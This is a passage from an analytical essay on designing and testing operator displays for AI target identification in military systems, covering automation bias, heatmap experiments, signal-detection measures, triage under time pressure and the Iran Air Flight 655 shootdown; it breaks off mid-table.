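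Relying on such logs can shift blame to the operator. Somebody else chose the classifier, set the threshold, decided how many targets each person had to review and left the ownership question off the panel. If the log contains only the operator's clicks, the operator is the easiest person to hold responsible, even if no operator could have caught the error. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB call the human user "ultimately responsible", though they also assign responsibility to the engineers who develop the AI.

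Koch's own account of responsibility supports the objection. He wants the system's design to guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, certify and prepare a system. But he also holds that responsibility requires the ability to act freely. An operator with two seconds and no practical way to defer had little freedom to act. To show this, the log would have to record how long the operator was allowed, how many other tracks were waiting, whether "investigate" was available, and who had approved those settings.

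## Testing whether highlights improve identification

Suppose a test team shows operators 100 hostile objects and 100 that are not hostile. Without highlights, the operators confirm 70 of the hostile objects and 10 of the others as hostile. With highlights, they confirm 80 of the hostile objects and 20 of the others.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects confirmed | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
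| Other objects confirmed | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.68 |

False confirmations, in which an operator confirms a non-hostile object as hostile, have doubled. A team that measured only accuracy, the share of correct decisions, would conclude that the highlights had no effect.

### Better judgement or readier confirmation?

Operators may confirm more harmless objects because they have become worse at telling them from hostile ones, or because they have become readier to confirm anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the two causes. It assumes that each object gives the operator an impression of hostility, which is stronger on average for hostile objects but varies from one object to the next. The operator confirms whenever the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions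 follow two bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[ z(*H*) + z(*F*) ] ÷ 2

*H* is the share of hostile objects that the operator confirms as hostile, and *F*, the false-confirmation rate, is the share of non-hostile objects that the operator confirms as hostile. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the bell curves for hostile and non-hostile objects, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The threshold *c* falls as the operator becomes more willing to confirm.

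In the invented test, *c* falls from 0.38 to 0, while d′ falls only from 1.81 to 1.68. If only the threshold had changed, operators who confirmed 80 hostile objects would have confirmed about 17 of the non-hostile objects. So about seven of the ten extra false confirmations come from greater readiness to confirm, and about three from poorer discrimination. With only 100 objects of each kind, the drop in d′ could easily be due to chance.

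A team needs both d′ and the false-confirmation rate, because operators can keep the same sensitivity while confirming many more harmless objects. The false-confirmation rate matters most when hostile objects are rare. In the sensor example, only 4 of the 200 tracks were launchers. Operators with these rates would falsely confirm about 20 vehicles without highlights and 39 with them. Highlights would also raise the expected number of launchers confirmed from 2.8 to 3.2.

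Approval rates cannot replace these measures. In the invented test, operators approve 40 per cent of all objects without highlights and 50 per cent with them. The rise would be the same whether the 20 extra confirmations were all enemy launchers or all lorries. Measuring trust has the same weakness, because operators can come to trust a display without getting better at spotting its errors.

### Right and wrong advice at West Point

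People who get advice from software can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following advice even though the available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues looked for both in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets and compared the 236 who took part with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

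The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times without a time limit, then did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer in each round, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

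None of the participants saw a highlight, so the experiment shows only how people respond to advice without one. The task was also easier than the operator's in one respect, because participants could tell friend from enemy by shape alone, whereas an ally's SA-22 may look just like the enemy's.

The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did. For the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the researchers estimated from a statistical model that civilians followed wrong AI advice 18.2 per cent of the time (margin of error 15.0 to 21.3) and cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1). The margins of error do not overlap.

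The paper also gives much lower rates of automation bias, 9.0 and 3.9 per cent. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds would have had it. That is close to the paper's count of 1,592. Roughly half of these rounds would have had correct advice.

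The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion, 45.1 per cent for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets. If only half the rounds had correct advice, participants would have had to reject it about nine times in ten to produce these figures. More probably, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, but these counts probably can't support that conclusion. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

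The paper also contains inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers at all. Its tables give 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. Cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

According to the figures in the text, cadets switched more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible with a real system, but it could not help the cadets here because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

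Military training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more often male, more often studied science or engineering, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, who barely beat guessing. Skill might explain the difference, since people who can't read the wing shapes have some reason to follow advice. But practice scores did not predict automation bias in the researchers' model, so skill may not be the explanation.

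The adviser in this experiment was wrong about half the time, an error rate no air force would accept from a classifier. Such frequent errors may have kept people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A cadet who resists a poor adviser might therefore still accept the rare mistakes of a good one.

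The experiment also covered only errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. The FCAS operator, for example, could overlook an SA-22 that the software has not marked.

### Approving strikes is a different task

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is a much larger military study, but it measured whether participants approved strikes. Its researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on human intelligence officers than when relying on software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.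 More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the abstract, according to which "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second experiment added three points of source data to each scenario, and the researchers measured approval of the strike and certainty about the decision. The features therefore do not seem to have been highlights on an image. Such source data is closer to what Koch asked about, which sensor decided the classification, than to a heatmap.

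A gap in approval rates does not show which group judged better. Suppose one group approves 60 per cent of targets recommended by human officers, and another approves 50 per cent of the same targets when software recommends them. The software group has rejected more good advice if all the targets are genuine, but may have caught more mistakes if half of them are wrong. Extra detail could close the gap by raising approval of the software's targets, which would lead to more strikes, or by lowering approval of the officers' targets, which would lead to fewer.

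In their plan for what appears to be the same project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) ask whether personnel defer more to AI or to human analysts. Researchers can answer this useful question about reliance without a set of objects whose identity they know. Approval also depends on traits of the person approving that have no bearing on whether a covered lorry is an SA-22. The commenter on Schneier's post says that approvals were more common among people who were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary.

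Another commenter asked how the finding of aversion fits with reports from Gaza, which the paper mentions, that operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter suggested that the participants might have behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

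Responsibility may also work differently in an experiment, where participants have little to be blamed for. The Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists' worry that personnel have less incentive to take care if they can blame a technical aid when things go wrong.

Neither of these studies tested image highlights. The mine hunters described earlier used heatmaps, which slowed them down without improving their classifications. Better evidence on how highlights affect people when the AI is wrong comes from factories and hospitals.

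### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI score alone with the same score plus a heatmap. In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects such as missing components. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one display, so any difference beyond chance must come from the heatmap.

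| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| False alarms | 4.8% | 0.4% | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

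Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective items found and the share of sound items passed. The false-alarm rates in the table are derived from that average, and the d′ values from those rates. The d′ values are approximate, especially the 4.1, because z changes steeply near 0 and 100 per cent.

The factory workers found more defects, rejected fewer sound products and caught more of the AI's mistakes when they had the heatmap. They took about five seconds per picture with or without it. Nearly three-quarters of those with the heatmap did better than the AI on its own.

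The radiologists also improved overall, but with the heatmap they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong calls. The drop of 6.9 points may be partly due to chance. If it is real, the heatmap made them more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they still improved because the AI was right often enough to outweigh the extra errors they accepted.

The doctors' false alarms fell for a related reason. The AI missed 28.6 per cent of the lesions but raised a false alarm on only about 7 per cent of the healthy X-rays, so doctors who agreed with it more often would tend to raise fewer false alarms. An ATR system that rarely misses a launcher but mislabels many lorries as launchers has the opposite fault, so agreeing with it more often would produce more false confirmations.

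Suppose operators using the confirmation dialogue treat 100 objects labelled "SA22 (83%)" as the radiologists treated the AI's calls. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, so 83 of the labels are right, and that every real SA-22 belongs to the enemy.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels confirmed | 60.1 of 83 | 68.1 of 83 |
| Wrong labels confirmed | 7.2 of 17 | 8.4 of 17 |
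| Correct decisions | 70% | 77% |

Accuracy rises by seven points, but false confirmations also rise. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off if both kinds of error did similar harm, but an armed force might not if it considers striking a family's lorry far worse than missing a launcher.

### Words persuade more than colours

Written explanations resemble part labels, since both name the evidence. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers told participants that each condition used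 a different AI, though the same classifier made all the suggestions.

Averaged over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions.

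Three expert radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. This differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe the X-ray accurately without showing what the classifier relied on. The ratings produce four combinations:

| | Explanation mostly wrong | Explanation mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion wrong | "Revealing": helps people notice the error | "Misleading": makes the error look sound |
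| AI suggestion right | "Confusing": puts people off good advice | "Convincing": supports good advice |

In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the experts rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively good, people were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. A part label that correctly marks a pipe-shaped object on a lorry's load could similarly mislead an operator.

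When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, participants with heatmaps were also 4.9 points less accurate than those with no explanation. When the two matched, participants with both text and a heatmap were the most accurate, by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 over heatmaps alone. Their gain over no explanation is less clear, because the paper reports it as both 4.3 and 6.3 points.

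The participants' preferences were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. On average, they ranked text alone first and heatmaps alone last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. A procurement team that chose a display based on operators' preferences might therefore pick the most misleading one.

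Explanations also slowed decisions. The average decision took 36.0 seconds without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. A few extra seconds matter little to a doctor reading an X-ray, but an SA-22 may launch at an aircrew within range in that time.

### Why the findings conflict

The results for heatmaps range from a large gain in the factory to none among the mine hunters. Results from other medical studies are also mixed. According to Kayser and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that visual explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task, while Tang and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from maps that located lung nodules.

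Much of the difference may come from what people can see when they look at the highlighted area. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting. If the heatmap coloured a corner of the circuit board, they could compare the two corners and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points may still see only an ambiguous shadow. An operator looking at a highlighted tarpaulin is more like the radiologist, and a reference photograph of an SA-22 would help only if the launcher were visible.

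The relative skill of person and machine also matters. The factory AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent, while workers who saw only its score reached 88.6 per cent, so they could improve a lot by following it more closely. Mine-hunting classifiers have no such lead over their users.

The share of wrong advice affects the overall result even if people behave in exactly the same way. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy from a highlight when the advice is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. Then

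overall change = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

With the radiologists' figures, *g* is 9.7 points and *l* is 6.9. The heatmap raises accuracy by 8.9 points if 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, by 4.7 points if 30 per cent is wrong, and not at all if about 58 per cent is wrong. Two studies with different error rates could therefore report a large benefit and almost none, even if people behaved identically in both. Average accuracy alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

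The experiments also presented the advice at different points. Kahn and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing any advice. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, participants received the suggestion with the image and said whether they agreed. People who have already answered may defend their answer, whereas people who see the suggestion before answering may look for evidence that supports it. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the order matters.

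### A test for the confirmation dialogue

None of these experiments shows whether highlights would help an operator confirm an SA-22 as hostile. A test that could do so would have to add the parts of the display one at a time:

| Display | What the operator sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide video and "SA22 (83%)" | The starting point |
| 2 | The same, with a magnified image | Against 1: the effect of magnification |
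| 3 | The same as 2, with the highlight | Against 2: the effect of the highlight |
| 4 | The same as 2, with a sham highlight | Against 3: whether the highlight's content matters |

The sham highlight would mark a plausible part of the vehicle without using the classifier. If operators did as well with the sham highlight as with the real one, the benefit would come from having any mark on the vehicle. If both highlights raised false confirmations equally, having any mark would be making operators more willing to confirm. The team would have to tell participants beforehand that some highlights might be uninformative, without telling them which.

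Display 3 needs separate versions for heatmaps and part labels. The chest X-ray results give some reason to expect that a part label will persuade more than a coloured patch, even when the label is wrong, but doctors' responses to sentences may not carry over to soldiers' responses to the word "Cannon".

The objects matter as much as the displays. If every SA-22 in the test belongs to the enemy, as in the FCAS demonstrator's scenario, the test measures only recognition of the type. The team should include at least these cases, all labelled "SA-22" by the software:

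| Object | Correct answer on type | Correct answer on owner |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy SA-22, uncovered | SA-22 | Enemy |
| Enemy SA-22 under a tarpaulin, in unfamiliar terrain | SA-22 | Enemy |
| Ally's SA-22 | SA-22 | Ally |
| Covered farm lorry | Not an SA-22 | Civilian |
| Decoy | Not an SA-22 | Enemy |
| Crane truck of a kind missing from the training images | Not an SA-22 | Civilian |

Operators should answer the two questions separately. The team must also give them some evidence of ownership, such as the vehicle's route or a list of the forces that operate the weapon nearby. Where that evidence doesn't settle ownership, the right response is to defer. The video should also include some SA-22s that the software has missed, to test whether operators overlook them while examining a highlight.

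The results need a separate column for deferrals. An operator who defers every difficult case will make few false confirmations, but may leave an aircraft exposed while someone else investigates. If the team counted deferrals as rejections, the same operator would seem to have rejected many real launchers.

How many labels should be wrong is a harder choice. A test in which half of them are wrong collects evidence quickly, but operators will soon learn to distrust the software. With a realistic share, such as 17 in 100, the test takes longer. The number of wrong labels needed to compare two displays is roughly

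*n* = 7.84 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong labels that operators confirm with each display. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 wrong labels per display. Detecting one as small as the radiologists' takes about 800. If each operator judges 100 labels with each display, the first needs 12 operators and the second 48. One operator's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers could be higher.

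Having each operator use all four displays reduces the effect of differences in skill. The team should vary the order of the displays and never show an operator the same object twice. It should also swap the objects between displays from one operator to the next, so that no display gets the easier lorries.

The participants should be people who would do the job, with enough practice on the system to know its usual errors. Wood's argument about handlers is a reason to test them again after some months of use, because by then they may have learned which heatmaps look strange, or they may have stopped looking at them. The experiments by Kahn, Senoner and Kayser and their colleagues did not follow people for that long.

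Time limits should match the mission. One version of the test might allow ten seconds per object while new tracks keep arriving, and another might allow several minutes. In Koch's dialogue, the operator chooses whether to open the highlight. Operators will probably open it more often for difficult objects, so decisions made with it open may look worse even if it helps. The analysis should therefore compare all decisions made when the highlight was available with all decisions made when it was not.

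Before testing begins, the team should write down what result would justify fielding the highlight. One possible standard requires that false confirmations rise by no more than a fixed margin on any kind of object, including unfamiliar ones, and that operators become either more sensitive or faster. The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, so a commander should set it with legal advice. In the invented test that opened this section, the highlights would fail this standard under any margin below ten percentage points, even though accuracy did not change.

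## Putting the dialogue together

In Koch's dialogue, the operator reads "SA22 (83%)" on the main screen before opening the magnified image. Someone who has just read that label will tend to look for a launcher. Designers could avoid this by hiding the label until the operator has described what the image shows.

### Looking before reading the label

An operator's opinion is a better check on the classifier's label if the operator forms it before seeing the label. Suppose that operators who haven't seen the label call 70 per cent of real SA-22s and 10 per cent of lookalike lorries "SA-22". If the operator and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, an operator's "SA-22" multiplies the odds that the label is right by seven. With a calibrated score of 83 per cent, the odds rise from 4.9 to 1 to about 34 to 1, or 97 per cent. Suppose instead that operators who have seen the label call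 90 per cent of the real ones and 60 per cent of the lorries "SA-22". Their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which gives 88 per cent. These rates are invented, and none of the experiments described earlier compared opinions formed before and after seeing the label.

However, looking first takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against correct advice. Hiding the label may also make little difference, because the FCAS demonstrator marks only vehicles that it classifies as air-defence systems, so the mark alone reveals the label. To avoid this, designers would have to also mark some vehicles that the software classified differently, which would take more of the operator's time but might reveal launchers that the software missed.

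A short question may provide most of the benefit. The display could show "What is on the load bed?" with four answers: launcher, covered load, other cargo, or can't tell. An operator who picks "covered load" and then sees the label "SA-22" has a specific reason to doubt it. Answering the question takes more thought than the confirming clicks that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB require after each step.

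### When the highlight should appear

Koch lets the operator decide whether to request a highlight. This keeps the screen clear, but an operator who sees nothing wrong with a label has no reason to request a highlight. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), by contrast, describes search-and-rescue drones that act without waiting for approval, so the display explains each change of behaviour automatically.

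Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five recorded missions. When two drones reported events at once with brief explanations, 64 per cent of viewers followed both events, compared with 48 per cent in a similar mission with detailed explanations. Each group was small, so chance could explain that gap. There was a much larger difference in checking between single and paired reports. More than 80 per cent of viewers checked the video or wanted to when one drone reported an event, but only about 20 per cent looked at both videos when two did.

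Even among people who had worked with drones, five of seven accepted a false report that a drone had found a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but they had no recordings without explanations for comparison.

Additional explanation did help in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with 131 students. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject software's choice between two uncrewed vehicles, and the software was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the trials, the display also showed how the software had reached its choice, including how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. In those trials, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding.

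These students made one decision at a time, and the explanation gave them facts they could use to work out the answer themselves. A part label can provide such a fact if the part is visible, but a coloured patch usually can't. The result therefore supports showing operators evidence they can check more than it supports showing a heatmap by default.

One reasonable compromise is to hide the highlight during the first look and show it automatically if the operator's answer conflicts with the label. For a covered lorry labelled "SA22 (83%)", the answer "covered load" would bring up the highlight, whereas a trigger based on low confidence would not. When the answer matches the label, the highlight can remain available on request.

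The display should also show the evidence for the leading harmless alternative, which may not be the type with the second-highest score. If "SA-22" ranks first, the second type might be another air-defence vehicle, and confusing the two might make little difference to what anyone does next. Confusing an SA-22 with a civilian lorry would matter much more, so the operator needs to see the evidence for "lorry" even if it ranks fourth.

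### The whaling ship

In the submarine scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the classifier gives 28 per cent to the civilian type "training ship" and 20 per cent to the military type "patrol boat". The software puts a red box around the vessel and warns that a wrong choice could harm the submarine or civilians. The officer then follows the heatmap for "patrol boat" to a harpoon at the bow, which shows that the vessel is a whaling ship.

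A side panel gives the vessel's range, course and speed. It also forecasts that the vessel may collide with the submarine if it is a fishing boat, or attack if it is military. Once the officer recognises the harpoon, only the risk of collision matters, and the officer orders the submarine to dive.

With only the heatmap for "training ship", the officer would have seen the rigging marked and might never have examined the bow. Neither label was correct, since the classifier's training data apparently included no whaling ships.

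HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB did not test this display on users, and their hand-picked example is easy. The harpoon was clear enough to recognise with digital zoom alone. The warning appeared because the scores were low and close together. But an unfamiliar vessel can also get one high score, as the crane truck did earlier, and then the officer would get no warning.

The two scores also add up to only 48 per cent, and the other 52 per cent belongs to types that the officer doesn't see. Many of those types may be military, since the developers would train this classifier on a database of fighting ships. If all of them were, the military total would be 72 per cent and the civilian total 28 per cent, even though the top-scoring type is civilian. The display should therefore show the military and civilian totals as well as the leading types.

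The officer might have ordered the same dive for a patrol boat. When the same action suits both possible classifications, nobody has to decide between them first. Likewise, if a pilot can easily fly around a possible SA-22, the operator can work on another track instead of confirming it.

### When to look again

Enlarging the image was enough to identify the harpoon, but a tarpaulin hides the load at any magnification. Another view is worth requesting if the operator can name beforehand something it could show that would change the decision. For example, a view from behind might show a gun barrel sticking out from under the cover. If the tarpaulin reaches the ground on all sides, finding out where the vehicle came from may help more than another picture.

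The view should also differ usefully from the last one. A second frame from the same angle will probably show the same shadow or fold, and the classifier may make the same mistake. If it then labels both frames "SA-22", the operator has much weaker evidence than two independent opinions would provide.

"Investigate" is a real option only if choosing it makes something happen. Suppose a drone needs three minutes to reach a vehicle and film it from another side. It can check three vehicles in ten minutes, so if the operator asks for six in that time, someone will have to decide about the other three without new evidence. The display should show how long the queue is and when each result will arrive, so that the operator can choose which vehicles most need the drone.

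In the camp-protection scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the officer can postpone a decision even if the system recommends acting, or act before it recommends anything, for example after a radio call from a scout. The alerts become more urgent as the time to react runs out, which shows the officer how much time is left but also makes it harder to choose to wait.

Small design choices can have a similar effect. If "Confirm" takes one click and "Investigate" opens a form, busy operators will probably confirm more often. One click should be enough to send the vehicle's position, the current image and the unanswered question to whoever controls the drone. The new image should appear beside the old one, for the same operator if possible, and the track should stay unconfirmed in the meantime. Commanders also need to accept deferrals, because operators can't freely choose "Investigate"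 if their superiors treat each deferral as a failure to decide.

### Asking questions in a chat

In the third scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the operator can type questions to an AI assistant. After ruling out an attack on an armoured vehicle near a school, the assistant reports movement around the vehicle. The camera is too far away to show what is happening, so the assistant recommends sending a drone. Software on the drone analyses the postures of the people there and reports wounded soldiers. The assistant then cites the relevant rules and concludes that there is no valid target.

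The drone's new view contributed the most here, because the operator could not have found the wounded soldiers by asking more questions about the distant image. It could still have misled the operator, since a person lying on the ground may be wounded, asleep or waiting to shoot. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB do not report testing this assistant with users either.

Letting operators ask their own questions helps most when the designers have not foreseen what an operator will need. For the SA-22, an operator might ask when the software last lost track of the vehicle, which other forces in the area have this weapon, or whether the same truck was there yesterday. A fixed panel with a field for every such question would be unreadable. If the system has stored the answers, the operator can find them quickly through chat.

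A mistaken assumption can also persist through a chat. In the scenario, the operator asks whether "the enemy vehicle" is an eligible target. The assistant checks the school and the rules, but the operator has assumed that the vehicle belongs to the enemy. If it belongs to an ally, every later answer may be consistent and still rest on that error. The assistant should state what the ownership judgement is based on before it discusses eligibility.

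Fluent wording can hide gaps in the evidence too. "The vehicle has a radar and launch tubes" reads the same whether a detector found both parts or a language model inferred them from the label. An operator who asks "Can you see the launch tubes?" may get a description of launch tubes because the question mentioned them. When the AI was wrong, written explanations persuaded doctors more than heatmaps did, so a well-written answer is a particular risk.

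HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB discuss two ways to build the assistant. The first uses the same catalogue of objects and rules as their rules check. People can trace its answers, but it is hard to build and extend. The second uses a large language model, which can handle a wider range of questions, but people cannot readily interpret how it reaches an answer. The model can first retrieve relevant documents and base its answer on them (retrieval-augmented generation), but HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB warn that outdated, biased or incorrect documents can lead to inappropriate suggestions.

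A safer design would use the language model to interpret the question and would take the answer from stored records. Each answer would give its source and time, such as "no radar emission detected, sensor on since 13:40". The system would label any inferences and would often have to answer "not known". The conversation would be less impressive, but the operator could check the answers.

### Twelve tracks in ten minutes

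Koch describes the time available for human involvement in such decisions as "ever-decreasing". An invented schedule shows what that does to the dialogue.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Look at the magnified image beside the wide view and say what is visible | 15 seconds |
| Read the label and compare the evidence for "SA-22" and "lorry" | 20 seconds |
| Check what the other sensors add and how old their reports are | 15 seconds |
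| Judge who owns the vehicle | 20 seconds |
| Check the rules and the surroundings | 10 seconds |
| Confirm, reject or investigate | 10 seconds |
| Total | 90 seconds |

If the operator has 12 tracks and 10 minutes, each track gets 50 seconds. The full dialogue takes 90 seconds per track, so the operator can complete it for only six. Two operators could cover all 12 in nine minutes, but a single operator has to shorten the dialogue or leave some tracks unreviewed.

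Suppose that 10 of the 12 tracks are enemy launchers and 2 are covered lorries, and that the operator picks the six tracks for the full dialogue at random. With the full dialogue, the operator confirms 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of lorries as hostile. With 50 seconds, those rates are 80 and 30 per cent.

| How the operator uses the 10 minutes | Launchers confirmed, of 10 | Lorries confirmed, of 2 |
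|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds for every track | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Full dialogue for six, the rest stay unconfirmed | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Full dialogue for six, the rest count as confirmed | 9.5 | 1.1 |

The operator does the same work in the last two rows. The rows differ only in how the system treats tracks that nobody has reviewed, and that setting raises the expected number of lorries confirmed from 0.1 to 1.1.

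A quick first look at every track can do better if some cases are easy. Giving each track 15 seconds takes three minutes and leaves time to finish the dialogue for five. Suppose five of the launchers stand uncovered at a site intelligence officers already know is the enemy's, and the operator confirms them all at first sight. The operator can then fully examine five of the other seven tracks. On average, this confirms 8.2 launchers and 0.1 lorries, and leaves two tracks unreviewed. If the first look settles no cases, the operator fully examines five tracks instead of six.

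The operator also needs a way to choose which tracks get the longer examination. Taking them in order of arrival is simple, but an enemy could use up the time with decoys. Starting with the lowest confidence scores would neglect tracks that the software has confidently misidentified, and showing operators those scores may not improve their judgement. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students rejected more wrong advice when the software was only "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more correct advice. Overall, the confidence information did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

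Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to explanations of actions that are both uncertain and consequential. For tracks, this could mean multiplying the chance that a label is wrong by the harm that would follow. Suppose a vehicle in an empty field has a calibrated score of 60 per cent, and another beside some houses has 83 per cent. If wrongly confirming the second would be five times as harmful, their priorities are 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and 0.17 × 5 = 0.85, so the operator should examine the second vehicle first even though its score is higher. The harm figures are a commander's judgement. Tracks that someone is about to attack should go ahead of those that nobody plans to act on. The operator could also examine an occasional track at random to catch kinds of error that the scores miss.

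Even a short dialogue needs practice. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a simulated low-level mission while drones proposed targets. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target and a reference object, with a statement about their relative positions. The aircrew had 10 seconds to mark the statement correct or incorrect.

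Half the statements were wrong, so guessing would produce errors half the time. At first, both groups did about as well as guessing, with error rates of 48 per cent in the first group and 51 per cent in the second. The first group then practised on 160 examples for about 45 minutes, seeing the right answer after each. A day later, its error rate was 25 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the untrained group. The trained group's average response time also fell, from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds.

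Training helped, but one answer in four was still wrong. The task was a spatial judgement with no highlights, no question of who owned the target and no option to defer. Feedback was also easy to give, whereas an operator at war may never learn whether a vehicle was really a launcher. Hurault and colleagues show that people need training to answer in ten seconds, but they do not show that ten seconds is enough to confirm a target as hostile.

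When time runs out, an unreviewed track should stay on the screen, marked "not reviewed", with a note of any completed steps. Pilots can treat it as a possible danger and keep their distance, but nobody should treat the software's label as confirmation and attack. If many tracks go unreviewed on every mission, the force needs more operators or more time, since a faster "Confirm" button would only hide the shortage.

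### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member first designated it "unknown, assumed enemy". Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

The official inquiry is less definite than Kahn and colleagues, who write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In an endorsement printed with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify aircraft types. But it did record accurate data that conflicted with what the captain heard.

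| | Data recorded by the ship | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
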